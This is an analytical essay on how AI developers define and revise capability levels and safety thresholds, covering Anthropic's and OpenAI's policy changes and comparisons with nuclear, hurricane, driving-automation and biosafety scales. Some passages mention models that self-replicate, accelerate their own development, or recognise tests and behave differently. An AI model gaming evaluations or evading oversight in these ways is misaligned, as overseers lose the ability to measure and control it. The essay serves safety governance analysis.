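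To keep up with its frequent releases, OpenAI runs tests that scale easily and periodically checks them with deeper studies. It also prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This saves work but could underestimate the chemical risk from a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

Even one threshold can require a great deal of evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data that the public cannot see. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but concluded only that it was "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

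More thresholds also produce more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a completely safe model against ten conditions, and each test wrongly flags 20% of safe models, as in the earlier invented example. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 89%. If each test wrongly flags only 5% of safe models, the chance is still 40%. Tests of the same model probably share some errors, which would lower both figures.

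A false alarm does less harm under a list of domain thresholds, however, because it affects only one domain. If the cybersecurity test wrongly flags a model, the developer restricts requests about cybersecurity without affecting biologists. On a single scale that assigns one level to the whole model, the same mistake would trigger the safeguards for every domain. Whether a list causes more inconvenience than a single scale therefore depends on how narrowly the developer can aim its safeguards. Anthropic stopped assigning levels to its models in 2024 for this reason.

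## How the meaning of levels and thresholds changes

When Anthropic stopped assigning safety levels to its models in 2024, it kept the name ASL-3 and used it for a set of safeguards instead. This is definition drift, a change in what a level or threshold means while its name stays the same. Drift can be justified, because a definition written in 2023 may turn out to be vague or wrong. But people can also change a definition to get a more convenient verdict, and readers can rarely tell the reason for a change from the new wording alone.

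### Three kinds of change

People replace a test when a system has passed it without having the ability it was meant to measure. A driving school whose learners had memorised the exam route would change the route but not its idea of a good driver. A clarification settles a case that the old wording left open. Moving the bar means changing the standard itself to avoid the consequences of reaching it. For a capability ladder, that consequence may be having to admit that a machine has matched people, while for a safety threshold it is usually the burden of safeguards.

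Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can look for these signs:

| Sign | Replaced test | Clarification | Moved bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | after a system passes | at any time, often when a borderline case appears | when a system is close to the bar or past it |
| Ability in question | the same | the same, described more exactly | a different or harder one |
| Earlier verdicts | the old score stands, with a new reading | mostly unchanged | reversed or no longer reported |
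| Reason given | an example of a system that passed and lacked the ability | an example of two possible readings | general, or none |

When a developer rewords a threshold as its models approach it, the timing alone is weak evidence that the developer is trying to avoid the threshold's requirements. Honest clarifications also tend to come late, because few people argue about exact wording while every model is far below the threshold. The best evidence comes from assessing the same model under both the old and the new wording. If the two results agree, the change did not help the developer avoid any requirements with that model.

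### Tests of human-level intelligence

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with what became the Turing test. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in a five-minute Turing test, passing the 30% mark often used as the threshold. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a more careful version in 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and in 36% when it was not. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements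 into questions, got 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o, so the judges were evidently reacting to style as well as intelligence. Metaculus replaces the five-minute test with a two-hour version.

Chess has a similar history. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and not just play chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and could only play chess.

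Many AI researchers accuse critics of moving the goalposts, because each thing a machine learns to do soon stops counting as a sign of intelligence. Critics usually reply that the tests were poor proxies for intelligence. Deep Blue supports this reply, because Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and Deep Blue did not. The reply is weaker when a critic drops a requirement that was valuable in itself. Someone who said in 2015 that a machine would be intelligent once it could discuss any subject sensibly can't later dismiss that ability as a proxy.

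Critics also cannot give this reply every time. If every test turns out to be a poor proxy once a machine has passed it, no result could ever show that machines have reached human level. Critics can avoid this problem by publishing their criteria in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests in 2019, made replacing the tests part of the method. He expects AGI to have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first version used coloured grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize did not consider o3 an AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and announced a second version of the tests that had been in preparation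 since 2022.

The second version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. The third, a year later, replaced the puzzles with games, which GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered within six months with the right harness. Most of the evidence suggests that these were replacement tests. ARC Prize had begun work on the second version two years before o3's result, kept the same aim, and went on publishing scores for the older puzzles. A test made of tasks that current models find hard will produce low scores at first, so a fall from 87% on one version to a few percent on the next does not mean that AI has become worse.

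### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The company kept that definition as its models improved, but its leaders began to use the term differently. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". A month later he called the term weakly defined and described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. That is an easier standard than the charter's, since a system could match people in many fields and still be unable to do most of their work. In August 2025 he told CNBC that the term was not very useful. Brockman did not define AGI when he used the phrase "AGI era" in September 2026.

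Changes in the meaning of "AGI" only confuse most readers, but OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the term legal consequences. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check such a figure, but it measures commercial success, and a narrow product could reach it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

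OpenAI had reasons to favour both an early and a late declaration. An early one would attract customers and attention, and could limit what Microsoft was entitled to under the contract. Either motive could have led to looser language, so we cannot tell from the changed usage which one mattered, or whether Altman had just come to find the old definition unhelpful.

### Anthropic's replication threshold

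Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. The tests for this ability changed before the threshold did. According to Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, staff replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which they considered a better measure of the same standard. Anthropic admitted that one could read the policy as requiring a formal amendment first.

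In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. The ability it described stayed roughly the same, but the consequence of reaching it became weaker, so the change was more than a clarification. The company no longer thought the ability required ASL-3, but its change log gives no test scores, so readers cannot tell from it how close the company's models were to having that ability.

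In the same update, Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research, which covers what is probably the more dangerous part of autonomy. A company trying only to escape its obligations probably would not have done that. But Anthropic also loosened rules that it had just failed to meet. It lengthened the testing interval after finishing its latest tests three days late, and it dropped a sixfold buffer that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and gave a sensible reason for each change, but a company needs better evidence to relax a rule it has just broken than to relax one it has kept.

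OpenAI made a larger change to how it treats the same ability. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, at a profit and with minimal instruction. OpenAI would develop such a model further only if safeguards lowered the risk. In 2025 it moved replication to its research list, which has no thresholds. Both companies may have learned that the threat was less direct than they had thought, though both also gained from the change.

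### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic has revised this threshold more often than any other:

| Version | Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | two separate thresholds: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that could, among other wordings, compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
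| 3.1 | April 2026 | a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, as distinct from a doubling of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | a doubling that also makes still faster progress likely; being faster than without AI is no longer enough |

The largest change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before publishing the new policy, Anthropic had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that threshold with confidence. The new threshold is met only if a model can replace the company's whole research staff or if progress accelerates dramatically. The timing and the harder standard are both signs that Anthropic raised the threshold as it became difficult to rule out.

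Anthropic kept much of what the old threshold required. A model past that threshold needed a written case about the risks of misalignment. Under the new policy, regular reports cover those risks, and misaligned AI has its own threshold. But the new policy lacks the early warning that the old threshold gave. Anthropic acknowledges in the current policy that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

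Version 3.1 was closer to a clarification. Readers had pointed out that AI "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to progress itself or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first. The two can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. On the productivity reading, the company would have been far past the threshold by its employees' estimates. On its policy page, Anthropic described the update as not significantly changing the substance, but its change log describes "some substantive changes" that better reflect its original intent.

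In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index, and slower growth in computing power would cut that gain to 5 without AI tools. If AI tools keep it at 10, they have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the measured rate has not changed. Anthropic excluded this case because the forces slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The threshold is meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic wrote "has proven difficult to operationalize".

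The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its August report. By then the models were very near the threshold. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With a result like that, the verdict can depend on small choices, such as which earlier years are used to set the normal rate.

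Other signs favour Anthropic. The company logged each revision with its reasons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the updated threshold near the beginning. It also declared the threshold met in November, when it could still have argued that the measured figure was below 2. This was easier than it would have been under the old policy, because meeting the threshold no longer implies a pause. The announcement was also easy to miss, since Zinner found it in an investor filing, with no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

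Anthropic may soon change the policy again. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met, so it could remove most doubt about its motives by stating whether the November finding would also hold under the new wording.

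### Persuasion and the lower levels at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI had four risk levels for persuasion. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium one matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model was as influential as someone who can change opinion across a country. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower.

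OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion in August 2024, one level below the point at which it would have had to act. Eight months later it removed the category, saying that persuasion fit its definition of severe harm poorly and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI did not introduce a new test for persuasion or define it more clearly, and it stopped reporting the rating. These are signs that OpenAI changed its standard. In 2023 it had called Critical persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe.

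However, OpenAI announced the change openly, and nobody had a good test for influence across a country. Parts of the old persuasion category also remained on the research list, with social engineering now under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. The change is best described as a deliberate narrowing of what the framework covers. Whether it was right depends on how much harm persuasion can do, which the change log doesn't establish. European law later led OpenAI to restore a similar category in its legal framework.

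Removing the Low and Medium levels did less harm. The 2023 release rule used Medium only to mean below High, so OpenAI could delete the label without moving the threshold. Outsiders lost some information because they could no longer see a model rise from Low to Medium before it caused concern. OpenAI had introduced the gradations in 2023 partly to "get in front of escalating threats".

One revision in the same update made a trigger easier to reach. In 2023 a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could produce working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI used nearly the same words to describe Astra when it classified the model as Critical in September 2026. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that no model can attack all software, although under both versions a model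 can also be Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies. OpenAI made this change more than a year before it had a model near the threshold. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August 2026 was under way after Astra had come close, so outsiders will find that rewrite harder to judge.

### Dated baselines

A developer can limit drift by tying a threshold to a year. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 and its researchers' work in 2024 as baselines, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. Without a date, "significantly more than existing tools" becomes harder to meet every time the tools improve. Small gains then add up unnoticed. If four successive models are each 20% more helpful than the last, the help more than doubles (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

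Fixing the baseline date causes a different problem as ordinary tools improve. In an invented example, 2% of beginners could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 5% can with the AI models now available to everyone, and 6% could with a new model. The new model triples the 2021 rate and so passes a threshold set at double that rate, but withholding it would lower the success rate only from 6% to 5%.

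The dated comparison shows how much danger AI has added in total, and the current one shows how much a single developer can prevent. If every developer used only the current comparison, the rate could rise from 2% to 6% without any company crossing a threshold.

OpenAI keeps the threshold the same but allows the safeguards to change. If another company releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Readers can then see that the model is still rated High and that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, which a quietly updated baseline would hide.

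Old baselines also become harder to measure. Testers who want a control group with the tools of 2021 can forbid chatbots, but they can't remove AI-written pages from the internet or make people forget what they have learned from AI. If the control group does better as a result, the measured benefit of a new model shrinks and the trigger may fire too late. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is easier to reproduce, because a developer that has kept its old models can give them to the control group. The comparison with researchers in 2024 will depend increasingly on memory, since many employees will never have worked under those conditions.

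Anthropic replaced the baseline in Version 3.0, which measured AI research against progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 uses both the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The observed rate will largely stay fixed, because the company is unlikely to see another period without significant help from AI. The expected rate is a hypothetical estimate that Anthropic can revise every year.

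### The harm done by drift

When the meaning of a ladder's levels changes, the main harm is that the record of progress becomes less reliable. Readers mistake a changed definition for progress, and forecasters get credit or blame for answering a different question. Others can usually correct this later by stating which version of the ladder they are using and rating old systems again. The harm is greater where money depends on the level, as it did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

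Raising a trigger threshold leads to more misses, whose harm no later correction can undo, while lowering it leads to more false alarms. Never revising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If OpenAI had kept its 2023 wording on cyberattacks, it would have had a ready argument for not treating Astra as Critical.

Sellers of AI and sceptics want to move the levels of a capability ladder in opposite directions, so each side has a reason to expose the other's changes. A safety threshold is usually set by a single developer, which also runs the tests and pays for the safeguards. Most of the commercial pressure is therefore to raise the threshold, and outsiders who might object, even those with as much access as METR had, can publish only what the developer allows.

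## How other fields separate description from alarm

Nuclear regulators and hurricane forecasters use one scale to describe how serious an event is and another to trigger a response. In AI, Morris and colleagues drew on the levels of driving automation for their capability ladder, and Anthropic drew on laboratory biosafety levels for its first safety policy.

### Rating a nuclear accident and responding to one

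The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's guide *The International Nuclear Event Scale*.

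The IAEA guidelines *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) tell officials to rate an event in hindsight, once they know enough about its consequences, and advise against using the rating to decide on an emergency response. A rating leaves out much of what that decision depends on, including the weather, the number of people living nearby and how quickly they can leave. The IAEA also warns against using ratings to measure a plant's performance, because the operator then has a reason to argue for a lower rating. Operators and regulators can spend a long time debating whether an event is level 0 or level 1, when the public only needs to know that it was minor.

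US plants start their response with emergency action levels. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines these as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers", and every operating plant must have them. Reaching one places the plant in one of four classes, which NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes together with the response that each class starts:

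| Class | Condition of the plant | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | safety could decline | staff stand ready and take the first steps |
| Alert | safety has declined substantially, or could | emergency staff are available, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation report for duty |
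| General Emergency | the reactor core is badly damaged, or shortly will be | measures to protect the public begin, as planned in advance |

The words "could", "probably" and "shortly" let a plant declare an emergency before anyone has been harmed. The triggers are much more concrete. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, a plant that is down to one backup source of electricity declares an Alert. If it loses that source too, it declares a Site Area Emergency, and if the loss is prolonged, a General Emergency. Operators can check the power supply without knowing how much radioactive material will escape.

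The most serious condition decides the class. A plant with four conditions at the Unusual Event level and one at the Site Area Emergency level declares a Site Area Emergency. Developers use the same "any one" rule for their domain thresholds.

The NRC does not require US plants to classify events on INES. According to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (about emergency preparedness)*, the agency itself sends the IAEA a rating if an event reaches level 2 or attracts international interest. A plant operator can therefore declare an emergency without first agreeing with anyone on the event's INES rating.

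### Fukushima

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shows how much time can separate the two decisions. An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the plant's power. *Responses Immediately after the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives the evacuation times below.

| Date (Japan time) | Response | INES rating |
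|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 19:03 | government declares a nuclear emergency | none |
| 11 March, 21:23 | evacuation within 3 km | none |
| 12 March, 05:44 | evacuation within 10 km | none |
| 12 March, 18:25 | evacuation within 20 km | level 4 for Unit 1, in the IAEA's report that night |
| 18 March | | level 5 for Units 1, 2 and 3 separately |
| 12 April | | level 7 for the three units together |

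An estimated 170,000 people had left the 20-kilometre zone by the time IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) reported the level 4 rating, although the evacuation was not yet complete. Radiation at the plant's main gate peaked on the morning of 15 March, three days before the level 5 rating. If officials had waited for level 5 to evacuate people, they would have acted after the worst exposure, and waiting for level 7 would have made them a month late.

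METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), from the ministry then in charge of nuclear safety, explains why Fukushima's rating rose from 5 to 7. By then, two Japanese agencies had estimated how much radioactive material had reached the air, one from an analysis of the reactors and the other by working backwards from measurements in the environment. Their estimates were 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity, here converted to the equivalent amount of iodine-131). Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* adds that the regulator now counted the three units as a single event.

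The estimates of the radioactive release from Fukushima in 2011 were about 7% and 12% of the release from Chernobyl in 1986, the only other accident rated level 7 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. The top level has no upper limit, so two accidents that differed roughly tenfold received the same rating, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had to explain the difference in words.

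When officials issued the first ratings, the information needed for a good one did not exist. The IAEA later worked out what they could have known in the first days. INES has three criteria, and the highest result decides the rating. The loss of cooling alone meant level 3. Damage to the fuel could have meant anything up to level 5, and the unknown release anything up to level 7. The IAEA suggests that officials in this position announce that an event is "at least Level 3" and explain what they are still trying to find out. It also warns that frequent revisions make the public think that nobody understands the situation. A rater who reports a range for an AI model on a capability ladder follows much the same advice.

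Japan's alarm also had a weakness, in the step that followed the trigger. The trigger itself was simple and observable: a plant had to notify the government after losing all its main (AC) power for more than five minutes. Under the national plan, officials would then use a computer model to predict people's radiation doses and decide whom to evacuate. The model needed an estimate of the release, which the loss of power at the plant made impossible to produce. According to the IAEA Director General's report on the accident, officials based their first evacuation orders on the condition of the plant instead. The report recommends planning to do so from the start.

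Homma argues in *Toward Enhancing Preparedness and Response Arrangements and Capabilities for a Nuclear Emergency* that a better model would not have solved the problem. Operators can detect or even foresee severe fuel damage, but they can hardly predict when the containment will fail or how much will escape. The IAEA therefore recommends taking protective action in all directions within a fixed distance as soon as a plant is in a severe condition. It accepts false alarms, in which no release follows, because waiting for a forecast would mean acting too late. Homma traces the approach mainly to the NRC. He also notes that Japan had rehearsed its own method in frequent drills without reviewing whether it was sound.

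Evacuation can also do serious harm. Officials had great difficulty moving patients from hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima, and the IAEA concluded that emergency plans must ensure that protective actions do more good than harm. A false alarm would have harmed those patients far more than a healthy family with a car, so a single rule for everyone in the zone was probably too crude.

### Hurricane categories and hurricane warnings

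The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, a category is now "based only on a hurricane's maximum sustained wind speed". Each category also gives an estimate of possible property damage.

The Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale used to give a typical storm surge (the rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore) and some evacuation advice for each category. For the strongest storms, the older text reproduced in the National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* mentions a possible "massive evacuation" of low ground within 5 to 10 miles of the shore. In 2010 the US National Weather Service removed the surge and flooding effects from the scale but kept the wind speeds (*NOAA National Weather Service to Use New Hurricane Wind Scale*, 2010).

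The surge figures were misleading because surge also depends on the shape and depth of the coast, the storm's forward speed and its angle of approach (National Hurricane Center, 2012). A hurricane that hits Florida's Gulf coast causes a much greater surge than an identical one on the Atlantic side. Hurricane Ike was only a category 2 storm when it reached Texas in 2008, but its surge was about 15 to 20 feet. Hurricane Charley, a category 4 storm, produced only 6 to 8 feet in Florida in 2004. Anyone who used the category to decide whether to leave would have misjudged the surge from both storms. The same problem arises when people judge an AI model's danger by its general capability level.

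Many people asked the weather service for a separate surge scale, but the National Hurricane Center doubted the value of one. It has since introduced watches and warnings for storm surge, so each hazard now has its own alarm. Even a category 1 storm can bring a deadly surge, floods or tornadoes, and the center stresses that people may have to evacuate from a storm of any category.

A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible in an area, and a warning means that forecasters expect them there. The National Hurricane Center issues a watch 48 hours and a warning 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, because preparing outdoors becomes dangerous once those winds arrive. Until 2010 the lead times were 36 and 24 hours, and better forecasts allowed the Center to add 12 hours to each.

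The lead time therefore depends on how long people need to prepare, just as an AI developer's lead time depends on how long it takes to build safeguards. The two alarms also require different degrees of certainty. During a watch, people check supplies and plan a route, which takes little effort, so the Center issues one when a hurricane is only possible. During a warning they may have to leave home, so the Center waits until it expects the hurricane. A developer uses the same arrangement when it starts building safeguards at one test score and switches them on at a higher one.

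An earlier alarm covers more people who turn out not to need it. Suppose hurricane winds will strike 100 km of coast, and a forecast made 36 hours ahead could be off by 100 km in either direction (the figures are invented). Forecasters must then warn 300 km of coast, two-thirds of which will see no hurricane winds. If they issued the warning 72 hours ahead and the possible error were twice as large, they would have to warn 500 km, four-fifths of which would see no hurricane winds.

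The weather service's tornado warnings give an average of roughly ten minutes' notice, and about seven in ten are false alarms. The service accepts that many false alarms because a missed tornado can kill people who would have taken shelter if warned.

False alarms still do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US regions with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. The study is observational, so other differences between regions could explain part of the effect. But it supports the worry that people will stop listening to AI developers after repeated false alarms.

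### The driving levels behind Levels of AGI

The standards organisation SAE International published its levels of driving automation, in a standard called J3016, in 2014 and last revised them in 2021. The levels classify the division of work between a person and a car:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | the person drives, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help |
| 1 | the car steers or controls its speed, and the person does the rest |
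| 2 | the car does both, and the person watches the road at all times |
| 3 | the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when asked |
| 4 | the car does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop |
| 5 | the car does all the driving wherever a person could |

The level applies to a feature, so one car can have a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for motorways. It reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and nobody has to measure how well it performs. A feature with a higher level is therefore not necessarily safer or more useful. Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system for the United States worked only on certain freeways at up to 40 miles per hour, while level 2 systems from other makers worked on most roads.

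Levels of AGI (Morris et al.) is only loosely comparable to the SAE levels, because it grades how well a system performs, which the SAE levels leave out. Its separate autonomy scale is much closer to the SAE levels, since it also describes how much of the work a person hands over.

SAE describes its levels as descriptive and technical, with no legal force of their own. California nevertheless used level 3 as the trigger for its rules on testing autonomous vehicles. A company that tested a car at level 3 or above needed a permit and had to report each time a person took over from the system.

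Tesla, for example, sold a feature called Full Self-Driving. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that became public in 2021, it explained that the feature was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. This answer was defensible under the definitions and kept the feature outside the testing rules, but customers heard the name more often than the level. The department accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022. In December 2025, after an administrative judge had found the marketing deceptive, the department gave Tesla time to correct it to avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars.

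Tesla thus had a commercial reason to make the feature sound more advanced and a legal reason to classify it low. AI companies could face the same incentives if a law attached duties to a level of AGI. The classification was also a poor guide to risk, since a driver who trusts a level 2 system too much can crash at high speed. The US road safety regulator partly addressed this problem in 2021 by ordering manufacturers to report serious crashes involving level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. It based the duty on an observable event, a crash, and used the levels only to define which cars were covered.

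### The biosafety levels behind Anthropic's ASLs

Biosafety levels are the closest of these scales to a list of safeguards. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (6th edition, 2020), a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines four levels, each a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building features. At level 1, staff can work on an open bench. Level 3 adds ventilation that draws air into the laboratory. At level 4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

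The NIH classifies microbes separately, in four risk groups based on how severe a disease they cause in healthy adults and whether prevention or treatment is available. According to the manual, a microbe in risk group 3 does not always need a level 3 laboratory. The laboratory has to carry out a risk assessment that also covers the procedure, the quantity of the microbe and the experience of the staff.

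For the virus that causes COVID-19, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised laboratories to do routine tests on patients' samples at biosafety level 2 and to grow the virus at level 3. The virus is the same in both cases, but growing it produces far more of it, which would make a spill more dangerous.

In Anthropic's first policy, an ASL number served as both a risk group and a biosafety level, which biologists keep separate. When Anthropic redefined ASLs in October 2024, it moved closer to the laboratory system it had borrowed from. It still had no equivalent of the step between assigning a risk group and choosing a biosafety level, in which someone considers the particular task, although its later threshold for misaligned AI takes some account of how people use a model.

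Biologists have also run into the rigidity that Anthropic complained of. In 2020 the World Health Organization rewrote its laboratory manual to put risk assessment first, partly because people had treated risk groups and biosafety levels as the same thing. Laboratories had been building expensive facilities for work that did not need them. Outsiders find risk assessments harder to check than a list of equipment, and Anthropic's more flexible policy has the same drawback.

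### Where the comparison with AI fails

All four fields can draw on records that AI developers don't have. Forecasters can compare every hurricane forecast with the path the storm took, so they know how large their errors usually are and can set the width of a warning accordingly. Microbiologists learned from accidents. Surveys by Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin, which the US biosafety manual cites, found 4,079 laboratory infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. When Anthropic defined its first safety levels, no AI model was known to have caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check a danger level against past cases.

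The nuclear record supports this contrast less than it seems to, because only two accidents have reached level 7. Nuclear engineers compensate for the lack of cases with physics. They know that fuel without cooling will overheat and eventually melt, so loss of cooling is a good trigger even at a plant that has never lost it before. AI researchers have no comparable causal chain from a test score to a disaster. A model that passes a biology test may or may not help a beginner make a weapon, and the largest trial so far did not settle the question.

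The other major advantage is physical instruments. An aircraft can measure a hurricane's wind speed, and two crews will get similar results. An AI test measures a proxy for the dangerous ability, and the result can change severalfold with the harness or the scoring rule. Measuring a storm also doesn't change its strength, whereas a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

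Instruments can fail too, as those at Fukushima did when the plant lost power. For US plants, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), which the industry wrote and the NRC accepts as guidance, treats an unplanned 15-minute loss of control room readings as grounds for declaring an emergency. An AI developer could copy this rule even without good instruments, by stating in advance that a test spoiled by cheating, or one the model clearly recognised as a test, counts as a reason to act until a better test is available. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat some doubtful results this way, but they decide case by case.

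The people who raise the alarm also have different interests. The National Hurricane Center doesn't produce the hazard it monitors and loses no sales when it issues a warning. A nuclear operator does lose money in an emergency, but it has to follow triggers that its regulator has reviewed, whereas AI developers write their own. Better instruments would not remove the developers' conflict of interest, but they would make it easier for outsiders to see when a developer had ignored a reading.

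## Whether one scale can serve both purposes

Nuclear regulators and hurricane forecasters need two scales because the quantity they use for description is a poor guide to the danger in a particular place. AI could be an exception because the same training makes a model better at writing essays, programming and finding software flaws. A model's general ability may therefore predict its dangerous abilities well enough for one scale to serve both purposes.

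### The case for one index

Jakub Pachocki's argument for perplexity is the most developed version of this idea. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly one process, training a very large predictor on a very large body of data. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then harness the intelligence that results. If he is right, abilities in biology, mathematics and cyberattack have a common source, and a developer that measures the source doesn't need to anticipate every danger. The index would also take little work to produce, because the developer could calculate it as soon as the first stage of training ends.

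Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, we can convert a score back into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next piece. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, gave it about 37%, and GPT-4, at 0.91, about 40%. The model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, at about 0.76, gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

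Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, found in 2025 that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. It also found that a single factor resembling general ability explained more of the variation in scores than any other. A second factor separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker in mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group.

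Such correlations make a single index look more useful than it is. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so even two unrelated abilities would be closely correlated across the models of 2023 to 2026. A developer already expects its next model to be better than the last, but it needs to know whether a model with an ordinary general score for its date could be extraordinarily good at cyberattack. Mowshowitz has the same doubt about Pachocki's mathematical example. He accepts that perplexity and mathematics improved together, but asks how much of the link exists only because everything keeps improving.

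At first sight, general and dangerous abilities separated in 2026. The best public score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with Epoch's figure of about 14 for the usual pace since 2024. But in May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cyber ability well above its own earlier trend. A developer that watched only the general index would have had little reason to prepare for a Critical model.

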